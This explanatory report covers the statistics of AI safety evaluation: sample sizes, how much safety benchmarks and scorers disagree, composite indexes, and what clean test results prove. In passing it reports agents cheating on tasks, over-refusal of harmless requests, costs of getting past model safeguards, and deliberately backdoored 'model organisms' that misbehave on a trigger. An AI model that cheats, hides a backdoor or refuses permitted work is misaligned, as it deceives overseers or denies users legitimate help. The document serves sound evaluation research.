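*N\** = (2.80 × standard deviation of the paired differences / difference to detect)²

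The factor 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. The standard deviation in the example is √0.054 = 0.232, so detecting a difference of 0.03 takes about 470 items. Detecting 0.01 takes nine times as many, or about 4,200. Clustering multiplies these numbers by the design effect. Comparing the rates of rare events also takes large samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

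Standard sample-size calculators can mislead when both systems are tested on the same items. Kotawala shows that three common tools and formulas give the number of items needed for each of two separate groups. Users who multiply that number by (1 − correlation) to account for pairing get about half the items they need.

For results that already exist, Kotawala proposes the *resolution ratio*, which is the number of items in the benchmark divided by the number needed to detect a gap as large as the one observed:

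*q* = *N* / *N\**

The example has a ratio of 500 / 471 = 1.06 if its items are independent and 0.53 if they are clustered. In the clustered case the difference is still significant, but if the true difference is 0.03, another test of the same size would detect it only about half the time. A ratio below 1 means that the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. It does not show that the systems are equal or cancel a significant result. For a single pair, the ratio is another way of expressing the p-value, with the advantage that it shows how many more items are needed.

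Of Kotawala's 40 comparisons, 11 had a ratio below 1, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. Every comparison with a gap above 5 points had a ratio above 1. Among the nine neighbouring pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten, four had a ratio below 1 when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and six did when the calculation accounted for clustering by subject.

Establishing the 0.003 gap between o3 and GPT-5.1 on HealthBench would take almost 58,000 conversations if their scores had a correlation of 0.7, and the benchmark has 5,000. Few buyers would care about a difference that small, so a hospital choosing between the two would do better to consider price, speed or performance on its own cases.

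### "No difference found" and "shown to be equivalent"

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small. The unpaired analysis of A and B found none, but its interval for A's lead ran from −0.007 to 0.067, which is compatible with both equality and a substantial advantage. To show that two systems are equivalent, an evaluator must choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then rule out anything larger in either direction.

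The usual test for equivalence is a pair of one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. With the clusters of five, the interval for A's lead runs from 0.006 to 0.054, so the data do not show equivalence within a margin of 0.05. With independent items, the interval would run from 0.013 to 0.047. B would then be both significantly worse than A and equivalent to it within 0.05, which is possible because a difference can be real and still be too small to matter.

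In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, the software that splits up tasks, calls tools or combines several model answers. Before the experiment, Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points for treating scores as equivalent. A scaffold called ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. In a separate comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended questions, factual recall scores differed by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, but Gringras could not show equivalence either. Gringras warns that averages like the ReAct result hide large differences between models on particular benchmarks.

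Often only one direction of difference matters. A hospital that uses A and is considering a cheaper B needs to know only that B is not much worse. A *non-inferiority test* checks this. If the hospital will accept a loss of up to 0.05, B fails with the clustered data, because A's lead could be as large as 0.054. B might pass with more items. The hospital should choose the margin before it sees the scores, since it could otherwise set one just wide enough to pass the system it prefers.

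A finding that two systems are equivalent also applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its rate of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions was within 3 points of that of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model's rate was 30 points lower.

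## Would another benchmark give the same ranking?

A difference between two systems can be statistically significant on one benchmark and disappear or reverse on another. To detect this, evaluators have to test the same systems on other benchmarks or change one part of a benchmark at a time, because adding more prompts of the same kind will not reveal it.

### Swapping prompts and scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines five benchmarks that test whether models give harmful answers. All five base their categories of harm on the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect them to give similar results. The researchers collected one answer to every prompt from each of 13 open models, then scored every answer with all five scorers. This produced 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer instead of the usual five. Because every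 scorer marked the same answers, randomness in the models' answers cannot explain the differences between scorers.

On the prompts from one of the benchmarks, ForbiddenQuestions, the average unsafe rate ran from 0.12 to 0.97:

| Scorer | What makes an answer unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 0.12 |
| HEx-PHI | It rates 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | 0.29 |
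| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| StrongREJECT | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | 0.45 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 0.97 |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer uses ChatGLM2-6B, an early small model, and produced rates near the maximum on the other prompt sets too. It can hardly distinguish one model from another, so the researchers left it out of the ranking.

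The order of the other scorers from lenient to strict depends on the prompts. On HarmEval's prompts, HarmEval's scorer flagged 57% of answers and StrongREJECT's flagged 21%, but on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts StrongREJECT's scorer flagged more than HarmEval's. Adding a constant to one benchmark's unsafe rate therefore can't convert it into another's.

The researchers measured how much each model's unsafe rate changed when they swapped the scorer but kept the prompts, and when they swapped the prompts but kept the scorer. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompt sets. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05), which the researchers call suggestive, not conclusive. Five benchmarks are also a small sample of those in use. Because the study treats each scorer as a unit, it cannot separate the effect of the judge model and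 its errors from that of the rubric or threshold.

Some prompts leave more room for scorers to differ. HarmEval uses prompts selected with a filter for toxic language, and the unsafe rates on those prompts had a standard deviation of 0.197 across scorers. StrongREJECT uses prompts with specific, checkable answers, and the standard deviation was 0.107. JailbreakBench's scorer gave the steadiest rates across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056. Its requirement for specific harmful detail probably helps, but its rates are also low, which leaves them less room to vary.

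### Which models change places

To set aside differences in overall harshness, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models under each combination of prompts and scorer. The models at the extremes barely changed rank. Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest, and two models that their makers had altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe.

The middle of the ranking was much less stable. The rank of WiroAI-Finance, a model tuned for finance, spanned nine positions, while those of the medical model Meditron3 and another finance model each spanned six. Some of this may be chance, because models with similar rates swap places easily. Even so, a hospital should not rely on one safety benchmark to choose between specialised medical models.

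The researchers also tested whether the benchmarks rank models similarly on particular kinds of harm, using a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959. If two benchmarks' privacy scores measure the same property, they should rank the models more similarly than one benchmark's scores for privacy and, say, fraud. The table gives the average rank correlations for five of the ten categories.

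| Category of harm | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed the test, and none by more than 0.03, a margin that means little with 13 models. The other six failed by much wider margins. A model that ranks well on privacy in one benchmark may rank poorly on privacy in another, although this could be partly because the researchers matched categories by name and the prompts under each name differ.

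The researchers read the prompts with the most disagreement and found many borderline cases. Some models refused a request about a political or racial topic but then explained the topic. A scorer that checks for any ethical concern may flag such an answer, while one that flags only answers with usable detail will pass it. Other prompts were about how data breaches expose private information, which a model can explain without helping anyone cause a breach.

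### The same questions in another form

Gringras changed both the scaffold and the form of the questions. The main experiment, the scaffold comparison described earlier, produced 60,112 scored answers from six leading models of early 2026. Its four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

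A smaller experiment put 220 questions to five of the models, once with answer options and once without:

| Benchmark | With options | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy resistance | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

*Percentage of safe or correct answers; the changes come from unrounded figures.*

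When the questions had no answer options, measured safety rose by about 5 to 20 points and measured knowledge fell. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so the scorer changed along with the format. The differences reflect both changes and do not mean that the models became safer.

The format also changed the order of the models. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with options, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% without them. Each score is based on only 70 questions, so neither 15-point lead is conclusive alone. The 30-point swing between formats is harder to attribute to chance. It is about 2.6 standard errors, counting each question once and ignoring the precision gained from pairing.

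One of the three scaffolds in the main experiment, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part in a separate call and then combine the results. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The calls that answered the parts almost never included the multiple-choice options. In a test on 200 questions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost points for four models, but none for Llama 4 Maverick. Much of the loss may therefore come from the missing options rather than from the model becoming less safe, though a company that runs its assistant this way would still get the worse answers.

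The average of 7.3 points describes few of the models well. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Among the five models with sycophancy results (Gemini 3 Pro has none), Llama 4 had the lowest overall score without a scaffold, 67.0%, and the second highest with map-reduce, 67.9%. Its score hardly improved, while the other four models' scores fell by 6 to 16 points. With map-reduce, the models in second, third and fourth place were within 1.4 points of one another, so their exact order is uncertain.

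### Would the average hold up?

One answer to such disagreement is to average over several benchmarks and hope that their peculiarities cancel out. *Generalizability theory*, a branch of measurement theory, estimates how well this works. It splits the variation in scores into lasting differences between models and differences that depend on the benchmark or scaffold. For a test with *n*_b benchmarks and *n*_s scaffolds,

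G = *V*_model / (*V*_model + *V*_model×benchmark / *n*_b + *V*_model×scaffold / *n*_s + *V*_rest / (*n*_b × *n*_s))

Here *V* stands for variance. *V*_model is the variance in models' scores if each model's were averaged over every relevant benchmark and scaffold. *V*_model×benchmark measures how much models' relative positions change from one benchmark to another, and *V*_model×scaffold does the same for scaffolds. The coefficient G, which runs from 0 to 1, is roughly the correlation to expect between models' average scores on two separate, equally large sets of benchmarks and scaffolds.

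A benchmark's overall difficulty does not enter the formula, because it affects all models equally. Gringras found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%, but most of the benchmark effect is due to some tests being harder. For rankings, the more relevant comparison is between the 1.5% that came from overall differences between models and the 1.9% that came from individual models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others.

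Gringras estimated G at 0.251 using four benchmarks and four scaffold settings, one of which was no scaffold. By that estimate, about a quarter of the variation in the models' average scores reflects lasting differences between them. These differences have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds an error of about 4.5 points. Gringras calculates that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51.

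The 95% interval for G is wide, running from 0, where the average would give no information about how the models would rank on other benchmarks of this kind, to 0.879, where the ranking would largely carry over. It is wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models, since Gemini had to be left out. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates of 0, 0.37 and 0.58, all with intervals that started at 0. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite Gringras for near-zero generalizability, but the October 2026 revision supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown this average to be reliable. G also depends on which models are compared, and would probably be higher for a mixture of very safe and very unsafe models, as the stable extremes in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings suggest.

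### How many properties do safety benchmarks measure?

An average makes most sense if its parts measure the same property. *Item response theory*, which testing specialists developed for school and aptitude tests, can help to check this. It models each answer as the result of two things, the strength of a model's tendency and the features of the question. In the version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used,

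probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The model's *ability*, θ, is its tendency to give the answer the benchmark rewards. The item's *difficulty*, *b*, is the ability at which a model passes it half the time. Its *discrimination*, *a*, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. If an item has a difficulty of 0, a model with ability 0 passes it 50% of the time. A model with ability 1 passes it 88% of the time if its discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if its discrimination is 0.5, so the item with higher discrimination separates the two models much better.

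The information an item provides about a model is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of passing. An item the model passes 98% of the time provides about one thirteenth as much information as an equally discriminating item it passes half the time. So a long list of prompts that nearly every model refuses adds little to a comparison.

The study, a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, tested 192 models on 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete results. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations between benchmarks. One dimension explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

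The researchers call the first dimension *refusal strictness*. Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also did well on the similar SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. The same models tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful and had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with the other two benchmarks. The second dimension, *truthfulness*, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The third, *contextual harm*, had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether there are two dimensions or three.

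The names of the dimensions are also uncertain. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet Do-Not-Answer fell in the truthfulness group and AdvBench in the contextual-harm group. The groups also match how the benchmarks were scored. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the first group, a classifier and a text-similarity measure scored the two in the second, and simple text matching scored the two in the third. The dimensions may therefore partly reflect the scoring methods, which would fit Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results.

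A plain average of the eight benchmarks would reward indiscriminate refusal. If a developer makes a model stricter, its scores might rise by 10 points on each of the three harmful-request benchmarks in the first group and fall by 20 on OR-Bench-Hard. With the other four scores unchanged, the average would rise by (30 − 20) / 8 = 1.25 points, because three benchmarks reward refusal and only one penalizes its main drawback, the refusal of harmless requests.

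Item response theory can also reduce the work of running several benchmarks. In an adaptive test, a program estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative item to ask next. About ten such items reproduced the rankings of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage faded with longer tests, and at 50 items a random selection estimated the full score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. A short version also has every fault of the full one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the theory to look for faulty items and describes one, a question about why brown rice cannot speak correct English. In the answer key, a reply with invented slang ranked above one that called the question nonsensical.

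### One benchmark, several properties

Even a single benchmark can mix several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that reports the average of five benchmarks. Four of them concern harmful requests. The 81 models passed an average of between 92% and 94% of items on three of these and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench, so almost all the differences in refusal came from HarmBench. In an equally weighted average, the benchmark with the widest spread of scores has the most influence on the ranking.

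The researchers then tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the HarmBench results. They hid a fifth of the pass-or-fail results, fitted statistical models from item response theory to the rest and measured how well each predicted the hidden ones. The best model with one ability had an average prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced this to 0.258. The copyright ability differed most from the other two. Whether an AI system reproduces a protected text depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with its caution about dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but by a smaller margin (0.278 compared with 0.293).

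Using a single score also affected comparisons between developers. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall score, the two groups still differed on 13 of the 398 usable items by more than chance would readily explain. When they matched the models separately for each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. Most of the apparent differences may therefore come from combining different kinds of request into one score, although matching within narrower groups can also hide real differences between developers.

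These results apply to HELM's way of running HarmBench. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends each request directly and uses its own grader, while the original benchmark adds 16 attack methods and uses a different grader. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a third version with 296 items. A buyer comparing HarmBench scores from two reports therefore needs to check how each test was run.

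### What the public indexes count

Several organisations publish safety rankings that cover many models, but they measure quite different things. The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with results for 56 models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations into one score, a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as chemical weapons and child abuse. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results for privacy give some support to that choice, but buyers will learn nothing about a model's handling of privacy from the score.

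Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without additional safety filters. This approximates the access that a determined misuser could get. The results are less informative about an open model that a hospital runs behind its own filters.

The security company Gray Swan does not combine its results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas and gives a separate rate for each. The company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Lower rates are better:

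| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that one attempt gets past the model's safeguards, and the third gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated. The order is the same in all three columns, so any set of weights would produce the same ranking. But the gaps differ in size. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about twice GPT-6.2 Astra's for biological misuse and ten times as high for cheating. A company that wants an agent to write software would care about the gap in cheating, which a combined score would obscure.

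*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks models by the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way past their safeguards. The method must work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. In July 2026, the estimate was below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no such method and put the cost above $14,000. FAR.AI describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since the testers tried only a selection of methods. The ranking also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused every request would come first.

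The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) takes the simplest approach. Its Risk Index, described in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. In the Future of Life Institute's similarly named *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of reviewers grades companies rather than their models' answers.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Any index that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones has to weigh one against the other. Suppose system A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while system B refuses 92% and answers 97%. If refusals have weight *w*,

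A's score = 98*w* + 80(1 − *w*)

B's score = 92*w* + 97(1 − *w*)

A's lead is 6*w* − 17(1 − *w*) = 23*w* − 17, which is positive only when *w* is greater than 17/23, or about 74%.

| Weight on refusals | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0 | 94.5 | B |
| 70% | 92.6 | 93.5 | B |
| 80% | 94.4 | 93.0 | A |
| 90% | 96.2 | 92.5 | A |

Neither system's answers changed throughout. Two honest evaluators could publish opposite rankings of the systems, and more testing would not settle which ranking is right, because the evaluators disagree about how much each kind of mistake matters.

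The ranking of two real systems can depend on how their scores are weighted. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS*, a benchmark about national security and public safety, reports a risk score and an over-refusal score, both out of 100 and both better when lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2. In a weighted average of the two scores, o1 would lead if risk had less than about 69% of the weight, and Claude would lead if it had more. Both models are now old, but the trade-off is not unique to them. Scale AI ranks models on risk alone, which amounts to giving risk all the weight, but prints the over-refusal score beside it, so readers can see the trade-off.

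A weight that sounds reasonable for percentages can imply an odd trade-off in practice, because harmful and harmless requests are not equally common. On a benchmark with 100 requests of each kind, A gives 6 fewer harmful answers than B and 17 more needless refusals, or about 3 refusals for each harmful answer avoided. Suppose instead that only one request in 1,000 is harmful and the systems behave as they did on the benchmark. Among 100,000 requests, A would answer 2 harmful ones and refuse 19,980 harmless ones, while B would answer 8 and refuse 2,997. A would then make about 2,800 more needless refusals than B for each harmful answer it avoids.

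That figure is probably too high, since the harmless prompts in such benchmarks usually look suspicious and most everyday requests do not. If only a tenth of harmless requests looked suspicious and both systems answered all the others, the figure would fall to about 280 refusals. Many people would accept that many refusals to prevent help with a chemical weapon, but hardly anyone would accept them to prevent mildly rude jokes.

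### The case for a single number, and the case against

People who choose a system have to weigh its strengths and weaknesses, and a published formula makes the weighing visible. Without one, a buyer may pick the measure that favours the system they already prefer. A combined score can also discourage blanket refusal. On Artificial Analysis's index, for example, refusing a harmless request earns no credit. Averaging also reduces noise if the parts measure much the same property.

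Part of the case against averaging safety benchmarks into a composite score is evidence that they do not measure one property. Duplicate tests and differences in how widely scores vary also give some parts of the average more influence than their official weights suggest. Because a composite score's reliability is so uncertain, Gringras leaves it out of a proposed safety scorecard and recommends a table of results for each benchmark and each way of using the model.

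A composite, like a rubric total, lets a good result on one kind of harm offset a bad result on another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates and ignore how severe each failure is. If a composite averages such rates, ten insulting replies count as much as ten sets of working instructions for a weapon.

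Other formulas can limit how far one result makes up for another. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), which combines safety with capability, scores each model by its distance from the best possible result instead of by a weighted mean. With equal weights, a distance of this kind would be √(2² + 20²) = 20.1 for A and √(8² + 3²) = 8.5 for B. Squaring makes A's one large weakness count for more than B's two small ones. The formula still depends on someone's judgement that a point of refusal and a point of helpfulness are worth the same.

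For a purchase or a release, the arguments against using a single score are stronger when the systems have different strengths, which is also when a single score would be most convenient. A hospital could first drop any system that falls below a set minimum on an essential property, such as refusing to help with self-harm. It could then combine the remaining scores using weights based on its own patients' requests, and repeat the calculation across the range of weights its staff find defensible. If the same system leads throughout, the choice of weights does not matter. If the leader changes, as it does between A and B at 74%, the staff have to decide which system's mistakes are more acceptable. They should also repeat the comparison with a second scorer, who may give different component scores.

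## How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. This clean result gives an observed unsafe rate of zero, but the true rate over unlimited similar requests may be higher. A model that answers one in 1,000 such requests harmfully would have a 59% chance of completing all 520 without a harmful answer.

The *rule of three* limits how high the true rate could plausibly be. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a note for surgeons, shows where the 3 comes from. A system with failure rate *p* passes one trial with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* trials with probability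 (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the bound is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. The surgeons' note applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger series, or 12 in 100 for a smaller one.

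The bound is the highest failure rate that the data leave plausible, so it is a poor best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The bound is 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old agent, but a record with no reactions gives little reason to think the new agent is more dangerous. When there are no failures to count, the best estimate depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback started from a loosely held belief that the two agents were about equally risky, and their best estimate after the 167 patients was 0.022%. A firmer belief with the same average, equivalent to having seen one reaction in 667 earlier patients, would have given 0.12%.

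### How likely is an acceptable system to pass?

A clean result is evidence of safety only if an acceptable system is more likely to produce it than an unsafe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares an unsafe system that fails at rate *p* with an acceptable one that fails half as often. Dividing their chances of passing all *n* prompts gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

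likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence that the system is acceptable. If the unsafe rate is 1%, an unsafe system passes all 520 prompts 0.54% of the time and an acceptable one 7.4% of the time, so the ratio is 0.07. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 7%. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, the chances of passing are 59.4% and 77.1%, so the ratio is 0.77 and the same person should lower their estimate only from 50% to 44%.

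Kaur calls the unsafe system's chance of passing the *false-certification probability*. This figure alone can make a test look stronger than it is. A system with a 1% unsafe rate passes 299 prompts only 5% of the time, but a clean result is 20-to-1 evidence against it only if the alternative is a system that always passes. A system with half that unsafe rate passes 22% of the time, so a clean result shifts the odds in its favor by a factor of about 4.5.

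| Unsafe rate | Chance that an unsafe system passes 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Prompts to cut an unsafe system's chance of passing to 5% | Prompts to shift the odds tenfold | Prompts to shift the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
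| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If the unsafe rate is ten times lower, a clean result needs about ten times as many prompts to be equally strong evidence. Changing the definition of "acceptable" helps only a little. Even if the acceptable system never failed, an unsafe system with a failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts, so the ratio would be 0.59.

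### Frequent harms and rare ones

Kaur concludes from these numbers that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for harms that an unsafe system would commit about once in 100 prompts. A clean run on AdvBench shifts the odds by more than a factor of ten for such harms, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. But Kaur also concludes that the benchmarks are far too small to test for very rare harms. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and a system with a 0.1% unsafe rate would pass it 12% of the time. A system with a 0.01% rate would pass 81% of the time. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be, but a test that most unsafe systems pass can support very few decisions.

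Kaur assumes a practical limit of 100,000 independent prompts. At that size, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Large developers can sometimes exceed 100,000 prompts, but the argument would still hold with a higher limit, since some harms matter even at a rate of one in ten million.

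The rates in these calculations are assumed too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured some real ones in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using AI graders to check how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The model gave disallowed answers about self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies and fabricated facts in 322. If those were the unsafe rates, shifting the odds tenfold would take about 124,000 clean replies for self-harm and 1,400 for fabrication.

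Harder prompts can make a rare failure frequent enough to test. On prompts that OpenAI had chosen because earlier models misbehaved on them, 21% of GPT-5.4's answers in the harassment category were unsafe, compared with 0.06% in ordinary use. A few hundred such prompts are more than enough to detect a 21% failure rate. A clean result would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for similarly difficult prompts, and whether test prompts resemble real use is a separate question.

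Comparing two systems takes even more prompts. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per system to distinguish a 1% unsafe rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% power. That is about eight times the 458 clean prompts that shift the odds tenfold for a single system.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

If exactly one of the *n* answers is harmful, the likelihood ratio becomes

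likelihood ratio = 2 × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^(*n* − 1)

The factor of 2 appears because the unsafe system is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. The rest of the formula is the evidence from the other prompts, all of which the system passed. For 520 prompts, the results are:

| Unsafe rate | Likelihood ratio, no failures | Likelihood ratio, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
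| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If an unsafe system fails on 0.01% of prompts, a clean result is almost no evidence, while one failure nearly doubles the odds that the system is unsafe. At about 0.133%, the two results are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, and above that rate a clean result is stronger. At about 0.27%, one failure is no evidence either way. Above that, even one failure favours the acceptable system, because an unsafe one would be expected to fail more often (at 1%, about five times in 520 prompts). At these rates, Kaur's finding that a clean sheet is "stronger" than a single failure means only that no failures is better news than one.

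These ratios concern how often a system fails. For some harms, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon, the more urgent question is whether the system can produce them at all. One confirmed harmful answer is very strong evidence that it can. If the procedure would wrongly report such an answer only 5% of the time, the finding multiplies the odds that the system has this ability by up to 20. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a system that can produce the instructions may do so very rarely. Kaur warns against setting the two figures side by side, since they concern different questions.

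### Trying the test on a system that should fail

The same reasoning applies to *red teaming*, in which people or programs actively look for ways to make a system misbehave. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign draws harm from an unsafe system and *q*₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. If *n* independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

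Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11. One such failure is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio would be 0.1 / 0.15 = 0.67, and at 90% its failure would be no evidence. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a red-team test informative.

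A test can also fail to separate systems because they all pass. In Williams and colleagues' study, neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to OpenAI's set of difficult prompts about extremism. But in real conversations, the rate of such answers rose more than fivefold between the two models, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

To estimate *q*₁, evaluators need a *positive control*, a system known to have the problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately build with a particular fault. One kind has a hidden backdoor and behaves harmfully only when its input contains a certain trigger. If a test cannot find the fault in a model built to have it, a clean result on another model is little evidence that the fault is absent. Kaur reports that developers often build such models but almost never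 publish how often their tests detect the faults.

The control must include enough campaigns. Suppose a red team finds the fault in all 20 of its campaigns against a control model. By the rule of three, its chance of missing the fault could still be as high as 14%, so *q*₁ should not be taken as 100%, which would make a later clean result absolute proof of safety. With *q*₀ at 10%, the ratio for one failed campaign could be as weak as 0.14 / 0.9 = 0.16. The red team should also try its method on acceptable systems to estimate *q*₀. Kaur considers this harder because someone must first establish that those systems are acceptable. If the system under test hides a fault that the control model shows openly, the control overstates the red team's chance of finding it.

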